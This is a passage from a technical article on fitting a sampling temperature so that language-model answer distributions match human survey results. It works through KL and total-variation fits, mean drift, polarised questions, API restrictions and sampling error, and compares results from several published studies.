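At the best temperature, the model's average log-probability is the same whether the options are weighted by the human shares or by the scaled model's shares. Mattei and Loureiro prove the corresponding result for a set of labelled examples. They also show that the curve of error against b bends upwards everywhere unless the model rates all the options equally, so there is at most one solution, and a computer can find it quickly.

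On the education item, the average for people is −1.99, using natural logarithms. For the model it is −0.15 at T = 1, because a collapsed model nearly always picks its most likely answer. Raising T makes the model pick unlikely answers more often, so the average falls to −1.74 at T = 3 and −2.26 at T = 4. It matches the human average at T = 3.44.

Many different distributions could satisfy the condition, because it equates only one pair of averages. Guo and colleagues show that temperature selects the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out, given the average likelihood the model assigns to people's answers.

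That also settles what error remains. KL divergence is the average of −log q_i(T) under the human shares, minus the human entropy. By the second form of the condition, that average equals the scaled model's entropy. So at the best temperature

$$D = H(Q_T) - H(P)$$

where P is the human distribution and Q_T the scaled model. In bits, the education item's answers have an entropy of 1.49 and the fitted model's have 1.58. The difference of about 0.09 bits is the remaining divergence, down from 1.39 before scaling. Because KL divergence is never negative, a temperature fitted this way leaves the model's answers at least as spread out as people's, and more spread out unless the fit is perfect. A model that was too uniform for the public ends up slightly too varied.

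If the answers people choose are, on average, less likely under the model than an option picked at random, no finite temperature satisfies the condition, and the best available distribution gives every option the same share. This happens when the model ranks the options in largely the reverse of the human order.

The size of the fitted temperature is a poor guide to how closely the adjusted answers match human ones. If one model's answer shares equal another's raised to the power 3 and rescaled, its best temperature is three times as high, but the remaining error is identical. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) used KL divergence to fit temperatures to human answers on test questions. Larger models tended to put almost all their probability on one option and so needed higher temperatures, but that alone doesn't mean the shape of their answers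 was worse.

Different definitions of "best" also lead to different temperatures for the same question:

| Aim | T | Shares, first to fourth option | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the human entropy | 3.1 | 63.0%, 19.4%, 10.7%, 6.9% | 0.15 |
| Lowest Wasserstein distance | 3.2 | 61.9%, 19.7%, 11.1%, 7.2% | 0.14 |
| Lowest KL divergence | 3.44 | 59.4%, 20.5%, 12.0%, 8.0% | 0.14 |
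| Lowest total variation distance | 4.1 | 53.8%, 22.0%, 14.1%, 10.1% | 0.12 |

At T = 3.1 the model has the same entropy as the public and almost the same mean (1.61 against 1.62), but about 15% of its probability is still on the wrong options. Comparing only entropy and mean would therefore make the match look nearly perfect.

The choice of measure matters more when the order is wrong. For the model with its first two shares exchanged, KL divergence is lowest at about T = 5.4 and total variation distance at about T = 12.

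### The mean drifts towards the middle

Many survey questions have ordered answers, and researchers often report the mean instead of the whole distribution. Raising the temperature changes the mean as well as the spread. At high enough temperatures, all options become nearly equally likely, so the model's mean ends up near the midpoint of the scale, 2.5 on the education item, whatever the public thinks.

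In the worked example, the drift at first brings the model's mean closer to the human mean. The model's mean starts at 1.04, too close to the "top priority" end, and reaches the human value of 1.62 just above T = 3. At T = 4, near the best temperature by total variation, it has overshot to 1.79 because of the extra probability on the two unpopular options, which are furthest from the answers most people give.

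Drift can be much larger on a long scale. The World Values Survey asks people to rate cheating on taxes from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10 ("always justifiable"). If a model gives 90% to the first point and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine, its mean is 1.5. The first point is 81 times as likely as any other. At T = 2 that ratio falls to its square root, 9, so the first point's probability drops to 50% and the mean rises to 3.5. At T = 4 the mean is 4.75. The mean moves this far because nine answers each gain a little probability, and most of them are far from 1.

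Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, point out that lowering the temperature also moves the mean, pulling it towards the model's most likely answer. In their tests on World Values Survey questions, temperatures below 1 made the predicted country means less accurate with every style of prompt. They propose a correction that changes the spread while holding the mean fixed. Holding the mean fixed is an advantage only if the model's mean was about right to begin with. The invented education model, with its mean of 1.04, would still overstate support for spending however widely its answers spread.

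Order preservation also limits how far the mean can drift. If a model's shares fall steadily from the first option to the last, they do so at every finite temperature. The mean therefore stays below the midpoint, and no temperature can match a population that leans towards the other end of the scale.

### When people have two peaks

Some questions split the public into two camps with few people in between. Suppose that 45% strongly support a policy, 10% somewhat support it, 10% somewhat oppose it and 35% strongly oppose it. To reproduce this split, a model must give both "strongly" options a higher probability than both "somewhat" options before temperature scaling.

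A model that has collapsed onto "strongly support" may well rank the other answers by how near they are to it, as the invented education model does. Using that model's shares again, the best temperature by total variation is about 5.8:

| | People | Model, T = 1 | Model, T = 5.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 45% | 97.0% | 44.9% |
| Somewhat support | 10% | 2.5% | 23.9% |
| Somewhat oppose | 10% | 0.4% | 17.4% |
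| Strongly oppose | 35% | 0.1% | 13.7% |

The distance is 0.21. The public is polarised, but the fitted model's distribution falls gradually from support to opposition. It gives the two moderate answers 41% instead of 20%, and less than half the actual share of strong opponents.

A model that favours a moderate answer does worse still. If its shares are 2%, 90%, 7% and 1%, "somewhat support" stays ahead of "strongly support" at every finite temperature, and "somewhat oppose" stays ahead of "strongly oppose". The two middle options therefore always have at least half the probability between them, although only 20% of people chose them. The distance can't fall below 0.30, and it gets that low only when all four options are equally likely, at which point the model's answers no longer depend on the question. Comparing means would barely reveal the problem, because the model's mean before any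 scaling is 2.07, about a quarter of a step below the public's 2.35.

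## How is a temperature chosen and applied to survey questions?

Researchers first have to measure the share of a model's responses that each answer gets at T = 1, because the formula for temperature starts from those shares. They then need human survey answers to fit T to and enough samples to keep random error small. They also need a model that accepts a temperature setting, and several leading commercial models no longer do.

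### Measuring the answer distribution

Researchers who read the probabilities of the option letters, as Santurkar and colleagues did, need to measure them only once, because they can then apply the formula for any T. Researchers can also set the temperature in the request, ask the same question many times and count the answers. This requires a new set of answers for each temperature, but it works even if the provider doesn't reveal any probabilities.

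If the answer is a single letter and nothing else affects the sampling, counting infinitely many sampled answers would give the same shares as the formula. In practice, the two methods often give different results. One reason is that an interface may report the probabilities from before it applied the temperature. Pavlovic and Poesio tried both methods with gpt-3.5-turbo at temperatures of 2, 0.8 and almost 0. For the formula method, they read the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens and averaged them over ten requests, because the values varied between requests. On all three of their datasets, the resulting distance from the human annotators was the same at every temperature to two decimal places. When they counted answers instead, the distance changed with the temperature. This suggests that the interface reported unscaled probabilities, although probabilities already very close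 to 0 and 1 would have changed little even if they had been scaled.

Researchers can check whether the reported probabilities already include the temperature by sending the same prompt at T = 1 and T = 2. If they do, the log-odds between two options will be half as large at T = 2, and applying the temperature formula to those probabilities would count the temperature twice.

A model can also express the same answer with different tokens. Suppose it gives "Yes" 40%, "yes" 40% and "no" 20%. Sampling at T = 2 adjusts each token's probability separately, so the two spellings of "yes" together get 74%. A researcher who first adds the two spellings to make 80% and then applies the same temperature gets 67%.

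### Missing options

Some interfaces report only the most likely tokens. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* gives a range of 1 to 20 for the number of these tokens a user can request. An answer option that isn't on the list appears to have a probability of zero, which no temperature can raise. Its real probability could be anything up to that of the least likely token listed.

That uncertainty grows as T rises. In the invented education model, the first three options have 97%, 2.5% and 0.4%. If the fourth is missing from a list whose least likely token has 0.01%, it can have at most 0.01% itself. This hardly matters at T = 1, but at T = 4 the missing option's share could be anywhere between 0 and about 6%.

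Cut-offs on sampling cause a similar problem. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches p. Anthropic lowered its default top-p from 0.999 to 0.99 in 2025 to improve answer quality and reduce tool-use errors, according to its *Release Notes*. In the education model, a top-p of 0.99 leaves only the first two options.

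Some programs apply the cut-off before the temperature and others after it. For the education model at T = 4, applying the cut-off first leaves two options, with 71% and 29%, while applying it second leaves all four, with 54%, 22%, 14% and 10%. Researchers who want the whole distribution should set top-p to 1 and turn top-k off where the interface allows it.

### Option order and reasoning

The order of the options in the prompt affects the answers whichever method researchers use. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) asked Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, 193 World Values Survey questions and reversed the answer scale in half of the samples. After they converted all answers back to the same 0-to-1 scale, the mean was about 0.2 higher with the original order. Changing the temperature can't remove this bias because it only rescales scores that are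 already biased. Williams and colleagues combined equal numbers of answers from the two orders so that the bias would partly cancel out.

A model that reasons before it answers needs different treatment. Its share for answer a is an average over all the chains of reasoning c that it might write:

$$P(a;T) = \sum_c P(c;T)\,P(a \mid c;T)$$

Suppose that at T = 1, 70% of a model's reasoning chains support A and 30% support B, and that the final answer matches the chain 99% of the time. A's overall share is then 69.6%. But a researcher who reads A's probability after a single chain will see either 99% or 1%, and might conclude that the model has collapsed onto one answer.

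When a model reasons before answering, raising the temperature affects every token of the reasoning as well as the final letter. This may change which answer the reasoning supports, or make the reasoning incoherent. The formula for rescaling option probabilities predicts neither effect, so researchers have to sample complete answers at each temperature they want to study.

### Fitting T to survey answers

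Fitting requires questions with known human answers and a measure of distance. The procedure for a global temperature is as follows:

1. Record the model's shares at T = 1 and the human shares for every question.
2. Split the questions at random into a fitting set and a test set.
3. For each candidate T up to a chosen limit, rescale the model's shares on the fitting questions and average their distances from the human shares.
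4. Keep the T with the lowest average.
5. Apply that T to the test questions and report the average distance there.

In symbols, the fourth step selects

$$T^* = \arg\min_T \frac{1}{N}\sum_x d\big(P_x,\,Q_x(T)\big)$$

where P_x is the human distribution on question x, Q_x(T) is the model's distribution at temperature T, d is the distance and N is the number of fitting questions. "Arg min" means the value of T that makes the average smallest.

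Fitting a per-question temperature is simpler:

1. Take one question, with its human shares.
2. For each candidate T up to the limit, rescale the model's shares and measure the distance.
3. Keep the T with the lowest distance, then move on to the next question.

Jo used both procedures on OpinionQA with the Wasserstein distance, with 70% of the questions for fitting, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. The validation questions were for selecting the best version of a fine-tuned model and aren't needed to fit a single temperature.

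Meister and colleagues fitted one temperature for each combination of dataset and prompting method. Including a description of a group or a few example answers in the prompt changes the probability the model gives each answer, so a temperature that suits one prompt may not suit another. They used the human answers to find the temperature that minimised the total variation distance between the model's answer distribution and the human one.

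A small example shows how much the choice of procedure matters. Suppose a model assigns a 97% probability to "yes" on each of three yes-or-no questions, while 60%, 65% and 90% of people answer yes.

| Method | T | Model's "yes" share | Average total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1 | 97% on each | 0.25 |
| Global T, lowest KL divergence | 3.7 | 72% on each | 0.12 |
| Global T, lowest total variation | 5.6 | 65% on each | 0.10 |
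| Per-question T | 8.6, 5.6 and 1.6 | 60%, 65% and 90% | 0 |

The per-question temperatures reproduce the survey perfectly, but the model's own answers don't differ across the three questions. The differences between 60%, 65% and 90% all came from the survey, through the fitted temperatures. Someone with a fourth question and no survey results for it would have to use a global temperature, and should expect an error closer to 0.10 than to 0. Jo likewise calls it unreasonable to assume that human answers are known for every question, especially those in the test set. A per-question fit shows the closest match that adjusting temperature could achieve.

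A global temperature is much harder to overfit, because one number can't encode the answers to a thousand questions. A random split can still make it look better than it is if near-copies of a question end up in both the fitting and test sets. Meister and colleagues found that OpinionQA may contain many such variants. Anyone who plans to use the temperature on a new subject should hold out whole polls or topics.

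The two global fits in the example differ because total variation selects the median of the human shares, 65%, while KL divergence selects the mean, about 72%. The model's shares are the same on all three questions, so moving them away from the median increases two of the total variation distances and reduces only one. If agreement on the third question rose from 90% to 99%, the KL fit would move to a lower temperature and the total variation fit would not change.

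The upper limit on T also affects the result. Matching Turkey's near-even split between democracy and the economy would take a temperature above 80. With Jo's limit of 10, the model that Durmus and colleagues tested would still give democracy 61%, about 9 points too high. Researchers should report how many questions had a temperature that reached the limit.

### How many answers to count

Counting answers adds random error. If an option's true share is p and the researcher collects n independent answers, the standard error of the measured share is

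$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About two-thirds of measurements fall within one standard error of the true share. The next table gives the standard error for an option with a true share of 50%. The last column gives the average total variation distance that random error alone would produce on the education item if the model's shares exactly equaled the public's.

| Answers counted | Standard error at 50% | Average distance for a perfect model |
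|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 points | 0.19 |
| 30 | 9.1 points | 0.11 |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 0.06 |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 0.03 |

Meister and colleagues measured random sampling error by drawing 30 answers at a time from the human distributions in their benchmark. The average distance between a sample and its source distribution was 0.115. A distance of 0.15 based on 30 answers may therefore be mostly random error, while the same distance based on 500 answers would indicate a real mismatch.

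Raising the temperature usually increases the sampling error. With 30 answers, the standard error is 3 percentage points for an option with a 97% share, but 9 points if a higher temperature lowers that share to 54%. A sample large enough to detect that a model's answers have collapsed onto one option may therefore be too small to measure how well temperature has corrected the collapse.

Applying the formula to answer counts from T = 1 is especially unreliable for rare options. An option with a true share of 0.1% has a 61% chance of never appearing in 500 answers. In the education model, rescaling the counts to T = 4 would then leave that option at zero, but if it appeared once, it would get about 11%. Sampling directly at T = 4 avoids this problem.

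The human shares also contain random error. OpinionQA's polls are large enough that the standard error for the whole panel is at most around 1 percentage point, before accounting for weighting. In one of the datasets that Pavlovic and Poesio used, most texts had only two or three annotators. Even with five annotators, the standard error at 50% is 22 points, so a temperature fitted to a single text would mostly reflect who happened to label it.

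### Invalid answers at high temperatures

When a model samples at a high temperature, every token in its vocabulary becomes more competitive, including the many that aren't valid answers. Suppose the four letters of the education item share 99.9% of the probability, and 100,000 other tokens share the remaining 0.1% equally. The chance of getting a valid letter then falls quickly:

| Temperature | Chance of a valid letter |
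|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 1.5 | 70% |
| 2 | 11% |
| 3 | 0.7% |

An equal split among the other tokens is the worst case, so a real model would deteriorate more slowly. A top-p or top-k cut-off would remove most of the unwanted tokens but might also remove rare answer options. Applying the formula only to the answer letters' probabilities avoids the problem because it excludes all other tokens.

Researchers usually discard invalid answers and calculate shares from the rest. When answers are single letters, this shrinks the sample but doesn't bias the shares, because the other tokens don't affect the ratios between the letters. In the example, 500 requests at T = 2 would produce about 55 valid answers, so a share of 50% would have a standard error of 7 percentage points.

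Discarding invalid answers can bias the result toward shorter options when the model has to write out its answers in full. Suppose each word has a 5% chance of being wrong. "A top priority" then comes out correctly 86% of the time, but "An important, but not a top priority" only 70% of the time. If the model begins the two answers equally often, the shorter one will make up 55% of the valid answers.

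Williams and colleagues asked Phi-3-mini to copy its chosen option exactly, and collected 500 answers per question at T = 0.9. They chose this temperature as a compromise, because higher temperatures brought the answers closer to the survey but also produced markedly more invalid ones. When the prompt described a member of a demographic group, 5% to 6% of answers were invalid, depending on the group. For OpinionGPT, a set of Phi-3-mini versions fine-tuned on Reddit posts from particular groups, the invalid share ranged from 5.5% for men to 14.4% for liberals. Non-response among survey participants was below 3% in every group.

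With an invalid rate of 14.4%, an option favoured by half of the valid answers could have a share anywhere from 43% to 57%, depending on what the discarded answers would have been. Readers can safely compare two temperatures only if the researcher reports the invalid rate at each.

### Which models still accept a temperature

Leading commercial models now give researchers less access to temperature and token probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and token-probability settings from any request whose reasoning effort is not "none". GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so researchers can't use these settings with them. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer "none".

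AWS's *Request and Response*, part of the documentation for Amazon's cloud service, lists a temperature range of 0 to 1 for Anthropic's Claude models, with a default of 1. Users can lower the temperature to sharpen the answers, but they can't raise it above 1 to flatten them, as a collapsed model requires. Meister and colleagues found in 2024 that Anthropic's interface didn't provide probabilities, so at the time users couldn't do the flattening themselves either.

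Newer Claude models no longer support setting the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies, lists temperature, top-p and top-k as unsupported from Claude Opus 4.7 onwards, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the same restriction for Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic's developer reference page, *Class*, confirms the change for top-p and top-k in models released after Claude Opus 4.6.

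OpenRouter ignores the unsupported settings without returning an error. A researcher who used it to compare T = 0.2 with T = 1 would get two samples from the same distribution and might wrongly conclude that temperature makes no difference. A developer's forum post, *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, reports that Anthropic's own interface rejects requests that include these settings, so the researcher would notice the problem there.

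Google's documentation still includes the temperature setting for some recent models. An example request to Gemini 3.5 Flash from Google Cloud sets the temperature to 0, top-p to 0.95 and top-k to 20. Anyone who adapts this example for a survey should change the top-p as well as the temperature. If the program applies the top-p cut-off before the temperature, a top-p of 0.95 leaves only the most likely option whenever that option has a probability of 95% or more, and the model then gives the same answer at any temperature.

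Even where a commercial model accepts temperatures above 1, the range may be too small. The maximum for gpt-3.5-turbo was 2, whereas the model in the invented education example needs a temperature above 3. Researchers can apply a temperature beyond the maximum only by calculating its effect on the token probabilities they have read from the model. Models with publicly available weights have no such limits, because anyone who runs one can read the score of every token and apply any temperature. Jo's experiments used such a model, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2.

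## How much closer do answers get to survey results when temperature is changed?

A well-chosen temperature can halve the distance between a model's answers and people's. In other tests the gain is small, and some fitted temperatures leave the answers further from the survey results than if every option got an equal share. The gain depends on the model, what the prompt says about the people to match, and how divided those people are.

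The most detailed results are from 2024 and cover GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B, which are now several generations old. The figures are therefore better evidence of how temperature affects a collapsed model than of how far current models' answers are from the public's.

### Fitting a temperature with the answers known

Meister and colleagues began with a test that needs no knowledge of public opinion. They told a model the probability that a biased coin lands heads and asked it to simulate one flip. A perfect simulation would give the token H the probability stated in the prompt. The model's token probabilities were far from the stated ones, and temperature scaling brought them closer. A model's answers can therefore concentrate too heavily on one option even when the prompt contains the correct distribution.

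If a model favours the likelier side of a biased coin, some temperature gives the right probability, and the same is true of any other two-option question. But a single temperature corrects coins of every bias only if the model exaggerates all the log-odds by the same factor. If that factor is 5, the model gives heads a probability of 88% for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and 98.6% for a 70% coin, and T = 5 corrects both. Survey questions are harder because the prompt doesn't contain the correct probabilities and many questions have more than two options.

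For the survey test, Meister and colleagues drew 100 questions from a set of contentious OpinionQA items and took the 100 GlobalOpinionQA questions on which countries disagreed most. They also asked 346 people to read book summaries and rate, on a four-point scale, how likely they were to read each book, which produced ratings of 235 books. The models had to match particular groups, such as Republicans, women or the respondents of one country. Every prompt in the main comparison named the group, and one version also gave the group's answers to five similar questions. Because the temperatures were fitted to the same kind of human answers that the models had to match, the conditions favoured temperature. These are the average total variation distances:

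| Model | T = 1 | Fitted T | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.273 | 50% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.296 | 35% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.469 | 5% |

The uniform baseline, which gives every answer an equal share, has a distance of 0.363 from people's answers. At T = 1, all three models were further away than this. With a fitted temperature, the two OpenAI models beat the baseline, but Llama still did much worse than it. GPT-4 was the furthest from people before scaling and the closest afterwards, which suggests that its large distance at T = 1 came more from extreme probabilities than from a lack of information about the groups' opinions. GPT-4 came closer still, at 0.229, when it wrote out percentages instead.

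Changing the temperature looks more effective when judged by calibration error, which fell from 0.28 to 0.07 for GPT-4 and from 0.20 to 0.06 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.13 to 0.11 for Llama. Even with the lower calibration error, GPT-4 still put 27% of its probability on the wrong options on a typical question, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a calibration score. Someone running a survey needs each question to be right, so total variation distance is the relevant measure.

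### Fitted temperatures that did worse than equal shares

Llama's distance of 0.469 can't be the best that temperature could do. Because a very high temperature makes the shares nearly equal, a search with no upper limit would always find a temperature that does about as well as the uniform baseline, if not better, unless some options had no recorded probability. The averages hide how often the fitted temperatures failed this minimum test. The next table separates the datasets and prompts, and adds results for prompts that didn't name a group:

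| Data and prompt | Uniform | GPT-4, T = 1 | GPT-4, fitted T | Llama 3 70B, T = 1 | Llama 3 70B, fitted T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA, question only | 0.381 | 0.714 | 0.451 | 0.688 | 0.661 |
| OpinionQA, group named | 0.381 | 0.507 | 0.224 | 0.460 | 0.417 |
| OpinionQA, group and examples | 0.381 | 0.491 | 0.200 | 0.444 | 0.394 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, group named | 0.486 | 0.508 | 0.325 | 0.462 | 0.546 |
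| GlobalOpinionQA, group and examples | 0.486 | 0.461 | 0.280 | 0.449 | 0.437 |
| Books, question only | 0.223 | 0.689 | 0.323 | 0.638 | 0.606 |
| Books, group named | 0.223 | 0.682 | 0.330 | 0.525 | 0.430 |
| Books, group and examples | 0.223 | 0.650 | 0.285 | 0.629 | 0.593 |

GPT-4 did worse than a uniform distribution in four of the eight rows, and Llama did worse in seven. These failures could come from the range of temperatures Meister and colleagues searched or from how they treated options with no reported probability, but they don't describe either.

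Suppose the search stopped at T = 10, and a model gave three of the education item's options a probability of one in a billion each. At T = 10, its most likely option would still have a probability of 73%. If that option were "a lower priority", which 8.2% of people chose, the distance would be 0.70, compared with 0.38 if every option had an equal share. Missing options can also keep the distance large. If only the letter for "a lower priority" had a recorded probability, the distance would be 0.92 at every temperature.

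Missing options are a more plausible explanation for the OpenAI models than for Llama, which Meister and colleagues ran from its public weights. For Llama, a low limit on T seems more likely. But a limit can't explain the fourth row, where fitting raised Llama's distance from 0.462 to 0.546. A search that includes T = 1 can't make the average worse on the questions used for fitting, so the fit may have used different questions from the scoring, or it may have gone wrong.

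Temperature can therefore bring answers closer to survey results than these figures show, because a researcher with a bad fit could return to T = 1 or choose a very high T. Taking the lowest of the uniform, unscaled and fitted distances in each row, and averaging over the rows that name a group, gives 0.25 for GPT-4 and 0.35 for Llama. A proper search could lower these averages but not raise them. GPT-4 is clearly better than the baseline of 0.363, while Llama is barely better.

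With temperature fitted, answers came much closer to survey results when the prompt named the group. On OpinionQA, GPT-4's fitted distance fell from 0.451 with the question alone to 0.224 with the group named, and GPT-3.5's fell from 0.398 to 0.298. With the question alone, both models did worse than a uniform distribution. When the prompt doesn't mention a group, the model gives the same distribution for Democrats and Republicans, and no temperature can make it fit both. Naming the group can change which options the model favours, and temperature can then correct how strongly it favours them.

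The book ratings left little room for improvement. People's ratings were spread fairly evenly, so giving each rating an equal share already came close to matching them. Each group also supplied only about 18 ratings per book. In this dataset, samples of 30 answers differ from their source by 0.115 on average. If the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, samples of 18 would differ by about 0.15. Even a perfect model would therefore appear about 0.15 away, compared with 0.223 for equal shares. GPT-3.5's result with examples, at 0.209, is the only fitted result in the three book rows that clearly comes near this range.

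### One temperature for every question, or one for each

How much does a single temperature lose by treating all questions alike? Jo compared the two approaches on OpinionQA with Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, and found these average Wasserstein distances:

| Setting | Distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.22 | |
| Global temperature | 0.17 | 23% |
| Per-question temperature, up to 10 | 0.11 | 50% |

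Using one temperature for all questions reduced the distance by 0.05, and using a separate temperature for each question reduced it by a further 0.06. More than half of the total reduction for this model therefore depended on knowing each question's human answers in advance.

The remaining 0.11 comes mainly from errors that temperature can't correct, in the order of the options and the proportions of the gaps between them, and partly from the limit of 10. Choosing temperatures better wouldn't reduce it, because every question already had the best one available. Random error contributes very little, since Jo worked from the model's scores and Pew's polls are large. With the same prompt and model, only a method that changes the shape of the distribution could remove most of what is left. Fine-tuning on survey answers brought the distance to 0.13 on questions the model hadn't seen.

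Jo places the answer options at positions such as 1 to 4 but doesn't specify whether the error of 0.11 is measured in steps or as a fraction of the scale. If it is in steps, turning the model's distribution into people's would mean moving 11% of the answers to a neighbouring option. If it is a fraction of the scale, it would mean moving a third of the answers by one step on a four-point question. By the same measure, the invented education model at its best temperature is 0.18 steps, or 0.06 of the scale, from the public.

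Jo gives no uniform baseline, so we can't tell whether the global temperature did better than giving every option an equal share. The model also has only one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A larger model might rank the options better and leave less error after scaling, but it might also be more collapsed and gain more from a global temperature.

### Small changes near the default

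Many researchers choose a temperature between 0 and 1 without fitting it. Williams and colleagues measured how much this choice matters for the World Values Survey. They tested Phi-3-mini with persona prompting, and OpinionGPT, which consists of versions of Phi-3-mini fine-tuned on Reddit posts. To compare the models' answers with the survey results, they used the Wasserstein distance divided by the scale's length for ordered answers, and total variation for unordered ones. They also report the variance of the answers, divided by the square of the scale's length.

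| Temperature | Persona: distance | Persona: variance | OpinionGPT: distance | OpinionGPT: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.235 | 0.068 | 0.223 | 0.104 |
| 0.7 | 0.230 | 0.070 | 0.214 | 0.106 |
| 0.8 | 0.224 | 0.073 | 0.205 | 0.108 |
| 0.9 | 0.219 | 0.075 | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| 1.0 | 0.213 | 0.078 | 0.192 | 0.112 |

Both distances fell with every increase in temperature, by 9% in total for persona prompting and 14% for OpinionGPT. Neither had levelled off by T = 1, where the sweep ended, so flattening the distribution at higher temperatures might have reduced them further. The results show only how much sharpening the distribution below T = 1 increases the distances.

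Changing the temperature has a small effect, but one large enough to distort a comparison between methods. At any given temperature, OpinionGPT's answers were closer to people's answers than those from persona prompting. But persona prompting at T = 1 scored 0.213, about the same as OpinionGPT at T = 0.7, so a study that tested the methods at those temperatures could have found no difference.

Persona prompting produced too little variance at every temperature. On 6 to 17 of the 193 questions, depending on the group, all the valid answers from 500 attempts were the same. OpinionGPT's answers often varied more than people's did, yet they kept getting closer to the survey results as their variance rose. Perhaps the higher temperature moved probability away from wrong answers on enough questions to outweigh the excess spread on others.

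Some of the measured variance had nothing to do with opinions. Under persona prompting, reversing the answer scale changed the average answer by about 0.21 of the scale. Half of the samples in the main experiment had the reversed scale, and mixing two equal groups of answers adds a variance of half the difference between their means, squared:

$$\left(\frac{0.21}{2}\right)^2 \approx 0.011$$

That is slightly more than the increase in variance from T = 0.6 to T = 1. If the sweep used the same mix of option orders, about a seventh of the variance at T = 0.9 came from the order of the options. A variance close to the human one would therefore be weak evidence that the model had reproduced real disagreement.

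OpinionGPT had the sharpest increase in invalid answers at higher temperatures, but Williams and colleagues don't report the rate at each temperature. A reader therefore can't tell how much of the improvement between, say, 0.9 and 1.0 might be due to a change in which answers they discarded.

Abels and colleagues measured the accuracy of the average answer instead of the whole distribution. Theirs is the only one of these studies to include recent large models. They tested twelve models, from small open ones to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 35 World Values Survey questions in ten countries. Most of the countries, such as Japan, Sweden, Ghana and Jordan, were chosen because their values are unusual by international standards, which makes the test harder. The error is the gap between the model's mean answer and the country's mean answer, as a fraction of the scale.

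Temperatures below 1, including the 0.3 that Miranda and Balbi (2025) used in *Simulating Public Opinion*, increased this error. Researchers sometimes take only the model's most likely answer, which is the limit as T approaches 0, because it is simple and repeatable. According to these results, that shortcut makes even estimates of averages less accurate.

Taking only a model's top answer discards its less likely answers, which still carry information about the mean. If a model gave the four education options probabilities of 60%, 30%, 7% and 3%, its mean would be 1.53, close to the public's 1.62. With only the top answer, the mean would be 1. Temperatures above 1 wouldn't necessarily improve the averages further, because flattening the distribution eventually pulls every mean towards the middle of the scale.

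### Flattening helps where people disagree

A temperature that suits divided questions can do harm where most people agree. Pavlovic and Poesio conclude that higher temperatures brought GPT-3.5's judgements of offensive and abusive text closer to those of human annotators. Their own figures support this for only some of the data. They used 101 texts from each of three datasets and collected ten yes-or-no answers per text at each temperature. The datasets differ in how often all the annotators of a text agreed. These are the total variation distances:

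| Dataset | Texts with full agreement | T ≈ 0 | T = 0.8 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD-Agreement (several subjects) | 42% | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| HS-Brexit (hate speech) | 69% | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| ConvAbuse (conversations with AI systems) | 86% | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

At T = 2, the model's answers moved closer to the annotators' on MD-Agreement, the dataset with the most disagreement, and further away on ConvAbuse, the one with the least. The change on HS-Brexit is too small to mean much with ten answers per text. The contrast is stronger for entropy. Between T = 0.8 and T = 2, the average gap between the model's entropy and the annotators' fell from 0.30 to 0.24 on MD-Agreement but doubled from 0.08 to 0.16 on ConvAbuse.

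An invented example explains the pattern. Suppose the model gives the majority's answer 97% on every text at T = 1, and each text has five annotators. At T = 2 the share drops to 85%:

| Annotators who agree | Distance at T = 1 | Distance at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.37 | 0.25 |

Flattening adds 0.12 to the distance on each unanimous text and subtracts 0.12 on every other text, so it helps on average only if fewer than half of the texts are unanimous. With a real model the break-even point would be somewhat higher, because flattening also reduces the error on unanimous texts where the model picks the wrong side. This is consistent with a clear gain at 42% agreement, almost no change at 69% and a loss at 86%.

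The gain on MD-Agreement also depends on the measure. Cross-entropy, which is related to KL divergence, was worse at T = 2 than at either lower temperature on all three datasets. On MD-Agreement, it was 1.35 at T = 2 and 1.19 at T = 0.8.

Surveys include both questions on which nearly everyone agrees and questions that divide people, so a single temperature for all of them is a compromise. If most of the questions used to fit it are contentious, the temperature will be too high for questions on which nearly everyone agrees. Meister and colleagues chose contentious questions for their OpinionQA test, so their temperatures might not suit a survey with more consensus.

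### When temperature does more than flatten

The studies use different measures, so the sizes of their distances aren't comparable, but each can be set against what equal shares would have achieved:

| Study | Model and data | Change in T | Change in distance or error | Closer than equal shares? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meister and colleagues | GPT-4, three datasets | 1 to fitted | 0.550 to 0.273 | Yes (0.363) |
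| Meister and colleagues | GPT-3.5, three datasets | 1 to fitted | 0.455 to 0.296 | Yes (0.363) |
| Meister and colleagues | Llama 3 70B, three datasets | 1 to fitted | 0.495 to 0.469 | No (0.363) |
| Jo | Llama 3.2 1B, OpinionQA | 1 to global fit | 0.22 to 0.17 | No baseline given |
| Jo | Llama 3.2 1B, OpinionQA | 1 to per-question fit | 0.22 to 0.11 | No baseline given |
| Williams and colleagues | Phi-3-mini with personas, World Values Survey | 0.6 to 1 | 0.235 to 0.213 | No baseline given |
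| Abels and colleagues | Twelve models, World Values Survey | 1 to lower values | Error in means rose | No baseline given |
| Pavlovic and Poesio | GPT-3.5, MD-Agreement | 0.8 to 2 | 0.25 to 0.22 | Yes (at least 0.27) |
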